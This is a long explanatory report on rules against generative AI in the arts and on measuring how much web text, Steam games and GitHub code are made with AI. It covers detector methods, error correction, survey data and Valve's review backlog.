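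Fairness to human makers matters more in the arts than in volunteer software, because artists compete for prizes and sales. The Indie Game Awards bar any game whose makers used generative AI during development, with no minimum amount and no exception for placeholders. When the organisers withdrew the two prizes from *Expedition 33*, they said its studio, Sandfall, had agreed on entry that it had used no generative AI. Sandfall's later removal of the AI-generated texture did not make the game eligible.

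Every entrant had to make the same declaration, and Sandfall's was wrong. That is a better argument for withdrawing the prizes than any advantage over *Blue Prince*, since a single texture can't have given Sandfall much of one. A stricter reading of fairness would also count time saved on work that players never see, which explains why the organisers don't limit the rule to the finished game. Studios that want to use AI can still enter other awards.

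In January 2026 Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, prohibited music and audio generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, along with any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. It said it wanted fans to be confident that people had largely created the music they found there. A singer can therefore still use AI to clean up background noise. The rule doesn't plainly cover AI-written lyrics that a person sings, and "substantial" leaves it unclear whether a human vocal over a generated drum track is allowed. Bandcamp can remove music on suspicion alone, so it can take down work that musicians made themselves.

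Editors of the English-language Wikipedia tightened their rules in stages, mostly over concerns about quality. In August 2025 they let administrators quickly delete pages with obvious signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references. That November they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to "generate or rewrite" article content.

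The guideline allows two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, if they check each one and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use it for a first draft of a translation, if they know both languages well enough to check the result. An editor can have a chatbot fix the commas in a paragraph about a battle but can't have it write the paragraph from her notes, even if every fact is right. Under the guideline, a writing style that resembles AI is not enough to justify punishing someone. Other language editions make their own rules.

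Pocketpair, the Japanese studio behind the survival game *Palworld*, also publishes other studios' games and refuses those that use AI. "We don't believe in it," John Buckley, who runs its publishing label, told the trade site Game Developer in 2025. He added that developers who are keen on AI can find plenty of other publishers. He didn't define the policy's limits, so it's unclear whether Pocketpair would accept a studio whose programmers use a coding assistant. In 2022, however, Pocketpair itself released *AI: Art Impostor*, a party game in which players make pictures with an image generator.

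An individual artist can set such a rule without a vote or a committee. In *Forbidding generative AI and LLMs on Pepper&Carrot*, David Revoy, who draws the webcomic *Pepper&Carrot*, describes adding a ban on generative AI to the project's code of conduct. He copied the text word for word from GNOME Calendar, an open-source calendar program. Sophie Herold, who wrote the text, had released it for anyone to reuse.

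## How much published text is written with AI

Keeping AI out of a magazine or an encyclopedia is harder when many people already write with it. Several research teams have estimated how much text on the web is written with AI by running large samples through AI detectors. Their latest estimates range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they counted different things.

### How a text detector works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model calculates how likely each word was to come next. After "The council voted to", for example, it gives "approve" a much higher probability than "dither". Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so a highly predictable text may be AI-generated. Text about an odd subject will be less predictable whoever wrote it. Binoculars, a free detector, allows for this by using two models and comparing how unpredictable the text is to them with how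 unpredictable they find each other's predictions.

Other detectors learn from examples. The company Pangram trains a model on many human and AI texts until it can tell them apart. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that em dashes appear about twice as often on the web as in 2023, and that the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction has nearly tripled. People use both too, so neither proves that a particular page was written with AI. A trained detector combines many subtler patterns into a score, and its user chooses the score at which a text counts as AI. A lower cut-off catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

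Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a news article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. If each detector wrongly flagged 2% of human articles, independently of the others, this rule would miscount only about 0.1% of human articles as AI-generated. But it would also count an AI-generated article as human if only one detector flagged it.

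### Correcting a count for errors

Suppose a detector flags 250 of 1,000 articles. Some of those are false alarms, and the detector has missed some AI articles. To estimate the real number, researchers need the false positive rate (the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags) and the detection rate (the share of AI texts that it catches). The formula is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

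If a detector flags 25% of articles, with a false positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, the estimated share written with AI is (0.25 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 26%. In a sample of 1,000 articles, that is about 261 AI articles. The detector catches 235 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the 739 human articles, for a total of 250 flagged.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied this correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, to scientific papers. They estimated the false positive rate from papers written before ChatGPT, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. The detection rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a large collection of ordinary web pages known to be AI-generated. Elazar and Antoniak assumed that their detector missed almost nothing. Other researchers test detectors on texts generated for the purpose, which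 may be easier or harder to spot than what people publish. Assuming that the detector in the example catches 72% of AI texts instead of 90% would raise the estimate from 26% to 33%.

### Four counts of the web

The best-known count is Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026. Graphite is a search-marketing firm, which companies pay to bring them visitors from Google and chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, made another count. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of websites. The largest and most recent count, from October, is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). All but Dolezal and colleagues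 took their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month.

| Study | Sample | What counted as AI | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published from 2020 to March 2026 | Text mostly AI-written or AI-assisted | 50% of articles from early 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, archived from 2021 to July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% of all pages; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch |
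| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | 35% of new websites |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, archived from 2019 to August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for detector errors | 24% of all pages; 33% of English-only pages |

Age explains much of the difference. Pages published before ChatGPT existed can't have been written by it but still count toward the total, which is why Pew's figure rises from 10% to 35% when older pages are left out. The 35% is less certain than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. The figure therefore rests on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July sample, and dated pages may differ from the rest. If 35% of all newer pages contained AI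 text, newer pages could make up at most about 27% of the web without pushing the overall share above what Pew found. If they make up more than that, AI text must be less common on undated newer pages than on dated ones.

Graphite's figure is the highest because it covers only articles and "listicles", such as "10 best hiking boots", and leaves out other pages, such as contact and product pages. Graphite also counts only pages with code that identifies them as articles to search engines. This probably over-represents sites that want traffic from Google, which have a strong reason to publish cheap text.

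Graphite's threshold of more than half the text makes little difference to its result, because detectors classify nearly every article as wholly human or wholly AI. One detector, Pangram, found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles. Another, GPTZero, labelled 6.4% "Mixed", and Graphite counted all of those as primarily AI. Because Graphite averaged three detectors, this could have raised its result by at most about two percentage points.

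Graphite has an interest in the subject, since companies hire it for advice on what to publish, but its tests are open to inspection. The three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed no more than 2% of the articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors changes the estimate for early 2026 only from 49.9% to 49.6%. An earlier version of the study used a single detector with a false positive rate of 4.2%, according to Axios, and its estimates were about three percentage points higher.

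Dolezal and colleagues judged each website by the longest paragraph on one page, if that paragraph had at least 100 words. Their 35% figure therefore gives a shop's one-page site as much weight as a newspaper's site with a million pages. It is also the oldest figure in the table, and they didn't correct it for errors.

### A disagreement about English pages

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages is harder to explain. Both studies cover old and new pages from the same archive, only a month apart, and both used the free version of Pangram's detector.

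Correcting for the detector's errors changes Pew's estimate only a little. The detector flagged 9.6% of pages in July, according to The National, and about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of AI text, as the free version did in one test by Visokay and colleagues, the estimate corrected for false positives and missed AI text would be 12%.

The cut-off is a more likely cause. Visokay and colleagues' cut-off wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, more than four times Pew's rate, so it probably also flags more pages with light AI editing. They also left out very short pages and removed menus and other clutter before running the detector. Pew used a page's whole body text, where a few AI-written sentences may be harder to find.

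Pew got similar totals when it checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's more accurate commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors separately by language, page length and type of site, and allowed for uncertainty about the error rates. But their second detector, Binoculars, was barely better than chance on real web pages, so their estimate depends heavily on one detector and on their assumptions about how much AI text it misses. The share of English pages with substantial AI text could plausibly be anywhere between the two figures.

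All four teams used some version of Pangram, so their agreement that AI text has spread quickly is weaker evidence than four independent methods would be. However, the other two detectors Graphite used show the same trend.

### Has the growth stopped?

By Graphite's count, the AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. Since early 2025 it has stayed close to 50%. Graphite suspects the growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. The plateau is some evidence against the prediction that AI will take over nearly all writing, since it happened in the kind of text where AI saves the most money.

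By contrast, Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text across the web as a whole rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

Both can be right. A website might start with 100 pages written by people, then replace ten of them each year and use AI for half of the new ones. AI's share of the new pages would stay at 50%, but its share of the whole site would rise from 0% to 5% in the first year and 10% in the second. AI's share of the web would likewise keep rising for years even if writers' habits stayed the same.

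This explains why the total is still rising, but probably not all of the acceleration. Businesses may also be using AI for product descriptions and other pages that Graphite doesn't count, or rewriting old pages with it. The levelling-off is good evidence about articles, but it doesn't show that AI writing in general has peaked.

### Newspapers

Newspapers have editors and reputations to protect, and they use less AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers published online between June and September 2025. The AI detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but independent tests have also found that it rarely flags human writing. The articles are more than a year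 old, and the share has probably grown since.

Small papers used AI much more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, and 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was 28% for weather reports and about 4% for articles on war. At one paper, the *Argonaut*, all the articles and reporters turned out to be AI-generated. Ansari and colleagues had already found a tenfold rise in fully AI-generated opinion articles at local outlets by the end of 2024. That multiple can mislead, because most flags from before ChatGPT were presumably mistakes, and a tenfold rise from almost nothing can still be small.

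Russell and colleagues also examined 44,803 opinion pieces published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged about 1% of them, but the share was rising. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of these papers' opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, for whom editors can't set rules as easily as they can for staff. Regular columnists hardly ever used AI.

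The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two prohibited it. At Pangram's reported error rates, only two or three of the flagged articles would have been written by people, with no AI use to disclose.

Disclosure would have been useful to these readers. When the researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated, 41 contained at least one invented or false claim, such as a made-up quotation, compared with five of 100 articles labelled human. Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that the web's factual accuracy fell as AI text spread, but their test was much less direct. It compared monthly error rates with monthly AI shares over less than three years, so it could easily miss a real effect. They also found that AI texts were much more cheerful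 than human texts and more similar to each other.

### Where AI text is still rare

Universities and governments publish little AI-written text. In Pew's 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, but about 1% on .edu and .gov. On .gov, that was roughly five of 669 pages, compared with about three of 852 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The corrected figures from Visokay and colleagues are higher, at 6.1% for .edu, 5.8% for .gov and 29.5% for .com. The .edu and .gov shares have both more than doubled since early 2024.

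The National took the low rates as a sign that many institutions are choosing not to use AI on their official pages. Some probably are, but some pages may also have been written before generative AI was available.

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The two least-connected groups accounted for about four-fifths of the growth since 2021, but much of that is due to their size, since they contain 70% of all pages.

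Google's search results similarly contain far less AI writing than a count of new articles would suggest. In June 2025 Graphite looked up 31,493 search terms and collected the articles on the first two pages of Google's results. It judged 86% of them human-written and 14% AI-generated. UTS reported that 82% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity were human-written. Some of the gap between search results and new articles is probably also due to age, because a good article from 2019 can still rank first.

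### What detectors miss

Better models alone have not so far stopped detectors from recognising AI text, although critics of these counts often argue that newer models write too well to be detected. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent leading models, and both detectors classified every text correctly. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), the latest version of Pangram caught 96.7% of fully AI-generated documents without wrongly flagging any human ones.

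Deliberate disguise works much better. "Humanizers" are programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on AI versions of scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram missed 19.4% of these before the rewriting and 98.5% afterwards. Students and paid reviewers have a reason to use humanizers, but the owner of a hiking-boot blog may not, unless Google punishes AI text. If publishers disguised enough articles to lower the detection rate to 75%, the true figure would be about 66% rather than Graphite's 50%.

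Light editing causes the opposite problem. When the researchers had AI refine abstracts that people had written, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them and GPTZero between 38% and 49%. A scientist who asks a chatbot to polish her English can therefore be classed with someone who had it write everything. Detectors also disagree about mixed texts. When Visokay and colleagues tested essays that people had written together with a language model, the free version of Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%.

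People may also be picking up AI's writing habits. If people who read a lot of chatbot prose start to write like chatbots, detectors will wrongly flag human writing more often than they did with texts from before ChatGPT. Researchers can't easily measure this because they no longer have a large supply of new text that they know is free of AI.

In the November test, Pangram classified as human 96% of the documents that people had written using ideas from AI. That label is correct for the prose, but AI still contributed to the documents. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of journalists said they used AI to edit their work, and about a third to generate text. Those shares are far above 9.1%, although a journalist who sometimes uses AI doesn't use it for every article. The counts also exclude most books, paywalled articles and social media posts, because Common Crawl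 can't reach them or they are too short to test.

### The 90% forecast

None of the four counts comes close to the 90% that Europol's report mentioned for 2026. The highest is from a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, which found detectable AI content in 74% of 900,000 new pages, as cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026). Counting pages with any AI content is closer to what the forecast's defenders usually mean, but it is also the most prone to false alarms.

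The forecast was wrong by a wide margin for text that AI wrote or substantially edited. It also covered pictures and video, which a count of text can't test.

*Dream machine* (2026) repeats a newer version of the prediction, with the date moved to 2030, that between 90% and 99% of online content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted. At the current rate of 8.1 percentage points a year, the share of all web pages with AI text would reach 90% in about 2034, and the share of English-only pages would reach it in late 2031. The overall share would have to grow by about 15 points a year to reach 90% by the end of 2030. This is possible, since the rate has nearly doubled once already, but growth would also have to continue well past the level where the AI share of new articles has stayed since early 2025.

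## How many new video games use AI

Counts of video games that use AI rely on developers to disclose it, unlike counts of AI text on the web, which rely on detectors. SteamDB counts the games with an AI notice on their Steam page. More than half of the games released on Steam in November 2026 had one.

| Period | Games released | With an AI notice | Without | Share with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
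| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 16,194 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 16,493 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 17,243 | 42% |
| November 2026 alone | 5,253 | 2,790 | 2,463 | 53% |

The yearly SteamDB figures come from GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, and the November figures come from Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). GaugeDB's separate count, *Steam games with AI disclosures*, puts the share for 2026 at 41.0%. GaugeDB leaves out adult-only games but still lists more releases for 2026 than SteamDB does, so the two sites must define a release differently. Their shares never differ by more than about two percentage points. The share across Steam's whole catalogue is only 13.3%, because more than half of the games came out before the rule.

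### Added games and replaced games

The yearly number of new games without an AI notice grew by 1,049 between 2024 and 2026, with a month of 2026 still to go. Games with a notice grew by 10,096, which was 91% of the total increase of 11,145. If AI games had replaced others and the yearly total had stayed at its 2024 level, their 42% share would have left about 10,700 games without a notice, not 17,243. A player who refuses to buy anything with an AI notice therefore has slightly more new games to choose from than two years ago, although they are harder to find among the rest.

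Games made with AI could still have replaced some made without it. By GaugeDB's count, releases without a notice grew by 15% in 2023 and 21% in 2024, but by only 4% in 2025. Some developers who would once have drawn or bought their art probably switched to AI that year, which would slow the growth in games without a notice but not reduce their number. A count of games also doesn't measure the effect on jobs, because a studio that replaces two of its three artists with an image generator still releases one game.

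This November, Steam released 2,463 games without an AI notice, up from an average of about 1,480 a month from January to October. Games made without AI probably didn't become two-thirds more common so suddenly. The season may explain part of the rise, but coding agents are a more likely cause, because developers apparently don't need a notice if an agent writes the code and they draw the pictures by hand.

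Much of the earlier growth was in games that hardly anyone bought. *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on the Godot game engine's forum, used SteamDB's data to argue that the increase in 2024 and 2025 was concentrated in games that Valve classes as "limited". Valve withholds some profile features, such as counting achievements, from these games until enough people play them.

### Haro's census

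*Three years of AI on Steam* covers the notices in more detail. Sulka Haro, who runs the studio behind the online game *Pax Dei*, published it in July 2026 under the name fragwyz. It includes all 53,597 games released in Steam's "Games" category from July 2023 to July 2026. Haro listed the games using Steam's own search and checked each store page for a notice. For games with significant revenue, he used the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, to find out when the notice first appeared.

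Over those three years, the number of games released each month without a notice rose from about 1,030 to 1,320, while the number with one rose from about 13 to 530. Games with a notice therefore accounted for 517 of the 807 extra games a month, or 64%. Haro puts their share of the growth at 60–90%, depending on which months are compared. SteamDB's yearly figures give 91% because they start in 2024, after a large rise in games without a notice.

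AI did not necessarily cause 60–90% of the growth. For example, a puzzle game with AI-generated backgrounds counts toward the AI total even if its developer would have released it without AI. Steam was also growing quickly before image generators became popular.

Haro extended the trend and found that games with a notice would pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, which he called a scenario, not a forecast. They passed half in November, but so far only in that month.

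Haro's revenue figures are much less certain than his counts. He assumes that a game sells 30 copies for every review it gets, and multiplies the copies by the list price. A $10 game with 100 reviews would be estimated at 3,000 copies and $30,000 in revenue. If only one buyer in 60 had written a review, the true figure would be 6,000 copies. The method also ignores discounts, lower prices in poorer countries, Steam's 30% cut and anything players spend inside free games. Haro considers the estimates good enough for comparing groups of games but not for judging any one game. Even comparing groups relies on buyers of AI games writing reviews as often as other buyers, and they may write more if generated art annoys some of them.

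By these estimates, the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the money. The median game with at least one review has made about $300, and 28% of games have no reviews. Games with an AI notice accounted for 3–6% of estimated sales in 2024 and 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026, still well below their share of releases. Their share of sales varies so much because it depends on one or two hits. In many quarters, the two biggest games with a notice earned 45–79% of the revenue from all such games.

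Haro also compared games launched in the same month, so that older games would not have an advantage. Those with an AI notice reached 100 reviews about 55% as often as the others, and this gap has not narrowed in two years. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reported that games using AI are just as likely to fail as those without it. That is roughly true of total failure, since nearly all games make almost nothing, but games with a notice are less likely to achieve modest success. The gap doesn't prove that AI makes games worse, because people who want to put little work into a game have an obvious reason to use AI, and some players avoid anything with a notice.

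### What developers say they used it for

Most notices are about pictures. Haro collected notices from 138 successful AI games, which had at least 1,000 reviews each, and from a random 400 unsuccessful ones, which had fewer than 50 reviews after at least nine months on sale. Of the unsuccessful games, 72% mentioned AI art, images or textures, compared with 57% of the successful ones. The successful games were about three times as likely to mention AI voices (24% against 8%) and translation (18% against 6%). A 2025 analysis by the research firm Totally Human, reported by Video Games Chronicle, had similarly found that 60% of notices concerned visual material such as characters and backgrounds.

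The successful games' notices are also longer and more defensive. Their median length was 22 words, against 13 for the unsuccessful games, and 59% used words such as "assist" or "supplementary" to make the AI's part sound small. Studios with more sales to lose seem to word their notices more carefully, so a big studio's notice may understate its use of AI. Of the unsuccessful games, 35% had a single line of ten words or fewer, too little to tell a buyer much.

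### Too low for one purpose, too high for another

SteamDB's 42% almost certainly understates the share of new games whose developers used AI. Valve's disclosure rule doesn't cover behind-the-scenes tools or discarded concept art, and some developers don't comply with it. Haro found that 22% of the AI games with significant revenue got their notice after release, and *Crime Scene Cleaner* got its notice 20 months after. The late notices cluster around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its rule, which suggests that many of these games should have had one from the start, though a few may have added AI content in an update. Small games attract less scrutiny, so a larger share of them may never get a notice.

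Late notices can also make growth since 2025 look smaller than it was, because a site that counts today's notices by release year will find more for 2025 than it would have found at the end of that year. Valve told developers at the start of November that its reviewers check the disclosures, so part of that month's rise to 53% could come from more honest disclosure rather than more use of AI.

But 42% is far too high as an estimate of how many games are AI-generated, since a game with one generated texture counts the same as a game that is wholly generated. Some games are almost wholly generated. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* described several in June 2026, in a week when 120 of more than 300 new games had a notice. AI produced the videos, images, music and dialogue of *My Summer Love Memories*, a romance game, and every image in *Typical NPC*, a visual novel.

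The action game *Crimson Desert*, the basketball game *NBA 2K27* and *Arc Raiders* are in the same column of the table. The remake of *Tomb Raider* will probably go there too if its notice stays up.

Large games have many more parts that AI could generate, but a generated part is usually a much smaller fraction of the whole. Small games with a notice range from a solo developer's hand-built puzzle with one generated painting to *My Summer Love Memories*. Small games vastly outnumber large ones, so they determine the share of releases, while a few large games determine the share of sales. Haro's 10–27%, though its method is rough, is therefore a better guide to what players buy than SteamDB's 42%. GamesRadar+ quoted a count by Alinea Analytics in which 83% of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched in one month never had more than ten people playing at once. That figure includes games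 made without AI.

### What developers tell the GDC

Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems, because developers can admit to using AI without risking sales. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January 2026, surveyed more than 2,300 people and found that 36% used generative AI in their jobs. The figure was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. Of all respondents, 52% said their company or department used it.

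Little of this use would lead to a notice on Steam. Among the respondents who used AI, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, and 47% each for daily tasks such as emails and for help with code. Only 19% used it to generate assets such as pictures or sounds, and 5% for features that players interact with. So about 7% of all respondents (19% of 36%) generated assets with AI, and about 17% used it for help with code.

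The share of games released in 2025 that had a notice (22%) can exceed the share of workers who generate assets (7%) because one person's generated assets are enough to give a whole game a notice. If each member of a ten-person team has a 7% chance of generating assets, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The real figure would be lower, because some of those assets would never reach players and colleagues tend to follow the same company policy. The survey also reached few of the people behind the smallest games. Only 8% of respondents identified as solo developers, and GDC said North America and Western Europe were over-represented. In another industry survey, held two months later, only about a fifth of respondents said they used AI at all, so these percentages depend heavily on who answers.

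In its summary of the results, GDC (2026) reported that 52% of developers thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% thought the effect was positive. Negative views were most common among visual and technical artists, at 64%, but 59% of programmers also held them.

The full report warns against comparing its results with earlier years, because the organisers changed the questions and the mix of people they asked. The new mix probably doesn't explain the rise in hostility, though, since the organisers tried to reach more marketers, investors and other business people, and respondents in business roles were more favourable to AI than artists and programmers.

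People who use AI don't always approve of it. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." An executive at a young independent studio said AI let a small team achieve more than it could have without it, which is Sweeney's argument about small companies. Sweeney could also cite the artist as a sign that AI will spread whether or not its users like it.

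### The queue at Valve

On 30 November 2026 Valve cancelled the February 2027 Steam Next Fest, a week-long festival of free demos that small studios depend on for publicity. According to Output Lag's *Steam Next Fest February 2027 is cancelled* (2026), the game *Probably Stolen* topped a chart of the most played demos at October's festival, and a week later it sold 200,000 copies in one day.

Valve gave three reasons for cancelling the February 2027 Steam Next Fest. A large increase in games, demos and add-ons had caused "significant delays" in its reviews, and the delays get worse before every festival. So many games now take part that Valve wants to rework how it presents them to players. New developers are also waiting longer than usual to finish signing up. Balofsky (2026), in *Steam Next Fest February 2027 Cancelled as Valve Plans Major Changes*, reported that Valve plans no replacement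 and that the next festival will run from 14 to 21 June.

Valve did not mention AI in any of these reasons. Plunkett (2026), in *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room*, called AI the obvious cause, and Hunt (2026), in *I don't blame Valve for cancelling February's Next Fest*, accused the company of pretending otherwise. They are probably right about the increase in releases, since games with an AI notice account for much of it. Their case is weaker for the sign-up queue and the slow reviews, because outsiders don't know how many of the new developers use AI, or whether those developers' games take longer to check.

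Valve's staff had been more open a month earlier, at an event for Korean developers. *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones* (Lee, 2026) quotes Tom Giardino, of Valve's Steam business team, as saying the company didn't want to be "gatekeepers telling developers which tools they should or shouldn't use". A developer in the audience described emails that threatened to clone a game with AI and release the copy first unless its maker paid. Giardino, who had not heard of this before, called extortion a matter for the police but asked developers to report it to Valve too. He said people had always copied games and AI had made them faster at it. He advised developers to keep improving the original, which is hard for a two-person studio whose rival can copy each update within days.

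Another developer complained about low-quality AI games at October's festival, which had 7,240 demos, 65% more than June's. *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a fifth of June's demos had an AI notice. Giardino's colleague Marc Wilkinson explained that Steam shows players demos almost at random for the first two days, to give unknown games a chance, and only then recommends games to suit each player. GamesRadar+'s *Valve acknowledges Steam's AI problem* reports that he accepted that this leads players to see some poor games, and said many people at Valve were working on the problem.

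Valve's remedies for slow game reviews are consistent with its refusal to judge developers' tools. It aims to review a game within three to five business days but now takes up to 12, largely because games that fail need a second review, according to *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026). Developers must now run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because Valve sometimes receives games that nobody has ever launched through Steam. Valve is also hiring reviewers, building tools to help developers find faults themselves, and improving its recommendations.

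Plunkett objects that better recommendations won't reduce the number of games arriving. The five-minute test probably won't reduce it much either, but it should reduce repeat reviews. If 5,000 games arrive in a month and 30% need a second review, Valve has to do 6,500 reviews. Halving the failures would cut that to 5,750, about 12% fewer. Steam's monthly releases grew by almost 40% between October and November, so Valve will need many more reviewers if growth continues at close to that rate.

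## How much software is written with AI

Valve apparently doesn't require a notice for AI-written code, so counts of Steam notices are weak evidence of how programmers work. Better evidence comes from surveys of programmers, classifiers that detect AI-written code by its style, and traces that coding agents leave in a project's files. By April 2026, agents had left traces in most of the busy new projects on GitHub and about a quarter of the older ones. Anthropic says its own model now writes more than 90% of its code.

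### What each method misses

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add a search box to a museum's website. The agent writes the code, and she changes a few lines and saves the result as a *commit*, a recorded change to the project's code with a named author.

A survey would count her as an AI user, but it would also count a colleague who asks a chatbot one question a week. A classifier could estimate how much of the site's code came from AI, but it might miss the search box if she edited it heavily or if the agent writes in a style the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. It also can't detect when AI suggested a design and she typed the code herself.

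The traces that AI tools leave in code repositories are more direct evidence. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that many agents read a guidance file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes how the project is organised and how to test it. Programmers often store this file with the code. Agents may also sign a commit as co-author or submit changes from their own account. But users can turn the signatures off, and older tools that finish a line as the programmer types leave no trace. A guidance file proves only that somebody set up an agent, which may have written very little.

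### New projects on GitHub

*Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, June 2026) reports the highest count. The researchers searched 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and compared them with older ones.

| | New projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects searched | 12,794 | 127,670 |
| With agent files | 60% | 15% |
| With agent commits but no agent files | 12% | 12% |
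| Conservative total | 72% | 26% |
| Higher estimate | 76% | 33% |

The agent files include some that the researchers never saw. A programmer can keep an agent's files off GitHub by adding them to a list of files to ignore, but that list is usually public, so other people can still see which files are on it.

The higher estimate allows for agents whose commits aren't labeled as theirs. Among the new projects with agent files, 73% also had commits that the researchers could trace to an agent. If the same share applies to projects that used agents but had no such files, the 1,510 that the researchers found through commits alone are 73% of a total of about 2,060.

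To enter the sample, a project needed at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), and it couldn't be a copy of another project. A new project had about seven months at most to collect 100 commits, and the researchers warn that this may favour projects that use agents. The effect could be large. For example, half of 1,000 new projects might use agents. If 30% of those reached 100 commits in time but only 12% of the others did, the sample would contain 150 projects with agents and 60 without. Agents would then appear in 71% of the sample, compared with 50% of all the new projects.

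The new projects are also unusual in that many are tools for AI agents, or add-ons for coding agents such as Claude Code, and their makers have an obvious reason to use what they are building. One developer had 110 projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft had among the new projects. But the rise extends beyond enthusiasts. Of Microsoft's 52 new projects, 63% had agent files, compared with 31% of its older ones.

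The 72% is therefore good evidence about busy new projects, but not about new software in general. The 26% is more relevant to programs people already rely on. It is rising quickly, up from 22% in the researchers' previous count in February, about six weeks earlier.

Many of the new projects use agents heavily. In one breakdown, more than a fifth of commits were AI-assisted in 41% of the new projects and 21% of the older ones. The 41% must be a share of only some of the new projects, not all of them as Robbes and colleagues say, because only 23% of the new projects in the breakdown had no detectable AI-assisted commits, compared with 44% of the full sample. Applying their more detailed figures to all 12,794 projects lowers the 41% to roughly 27%.

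The true share may be higher, because the researchers found signs of hidden use. The median commit that appeared to be a person's own work added ten lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more at a time, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them. The increase could also reflect the projects' youth, since programmers naturally add more code when starting a project than when maintaining one. But the median AI-assisted commit grew only from 30 lines to 42 in the same comparison, so youth probably doesn't explain all of it.

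### Python code before agents

Coding agents became popular in 2025. For earlier years, the best evidence is a classifier from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job.

To train the classifier, the researchers started mainly with functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Because the human and AI code did the same jobs, the classifier was less likely to mistake a difference in purpose for a difference in style. The researchers ran the classifier on 80 million GitHub commits made by 200,000 developers from 2018 to 2024, and corrected for its errors with a formula others have used for web pages.

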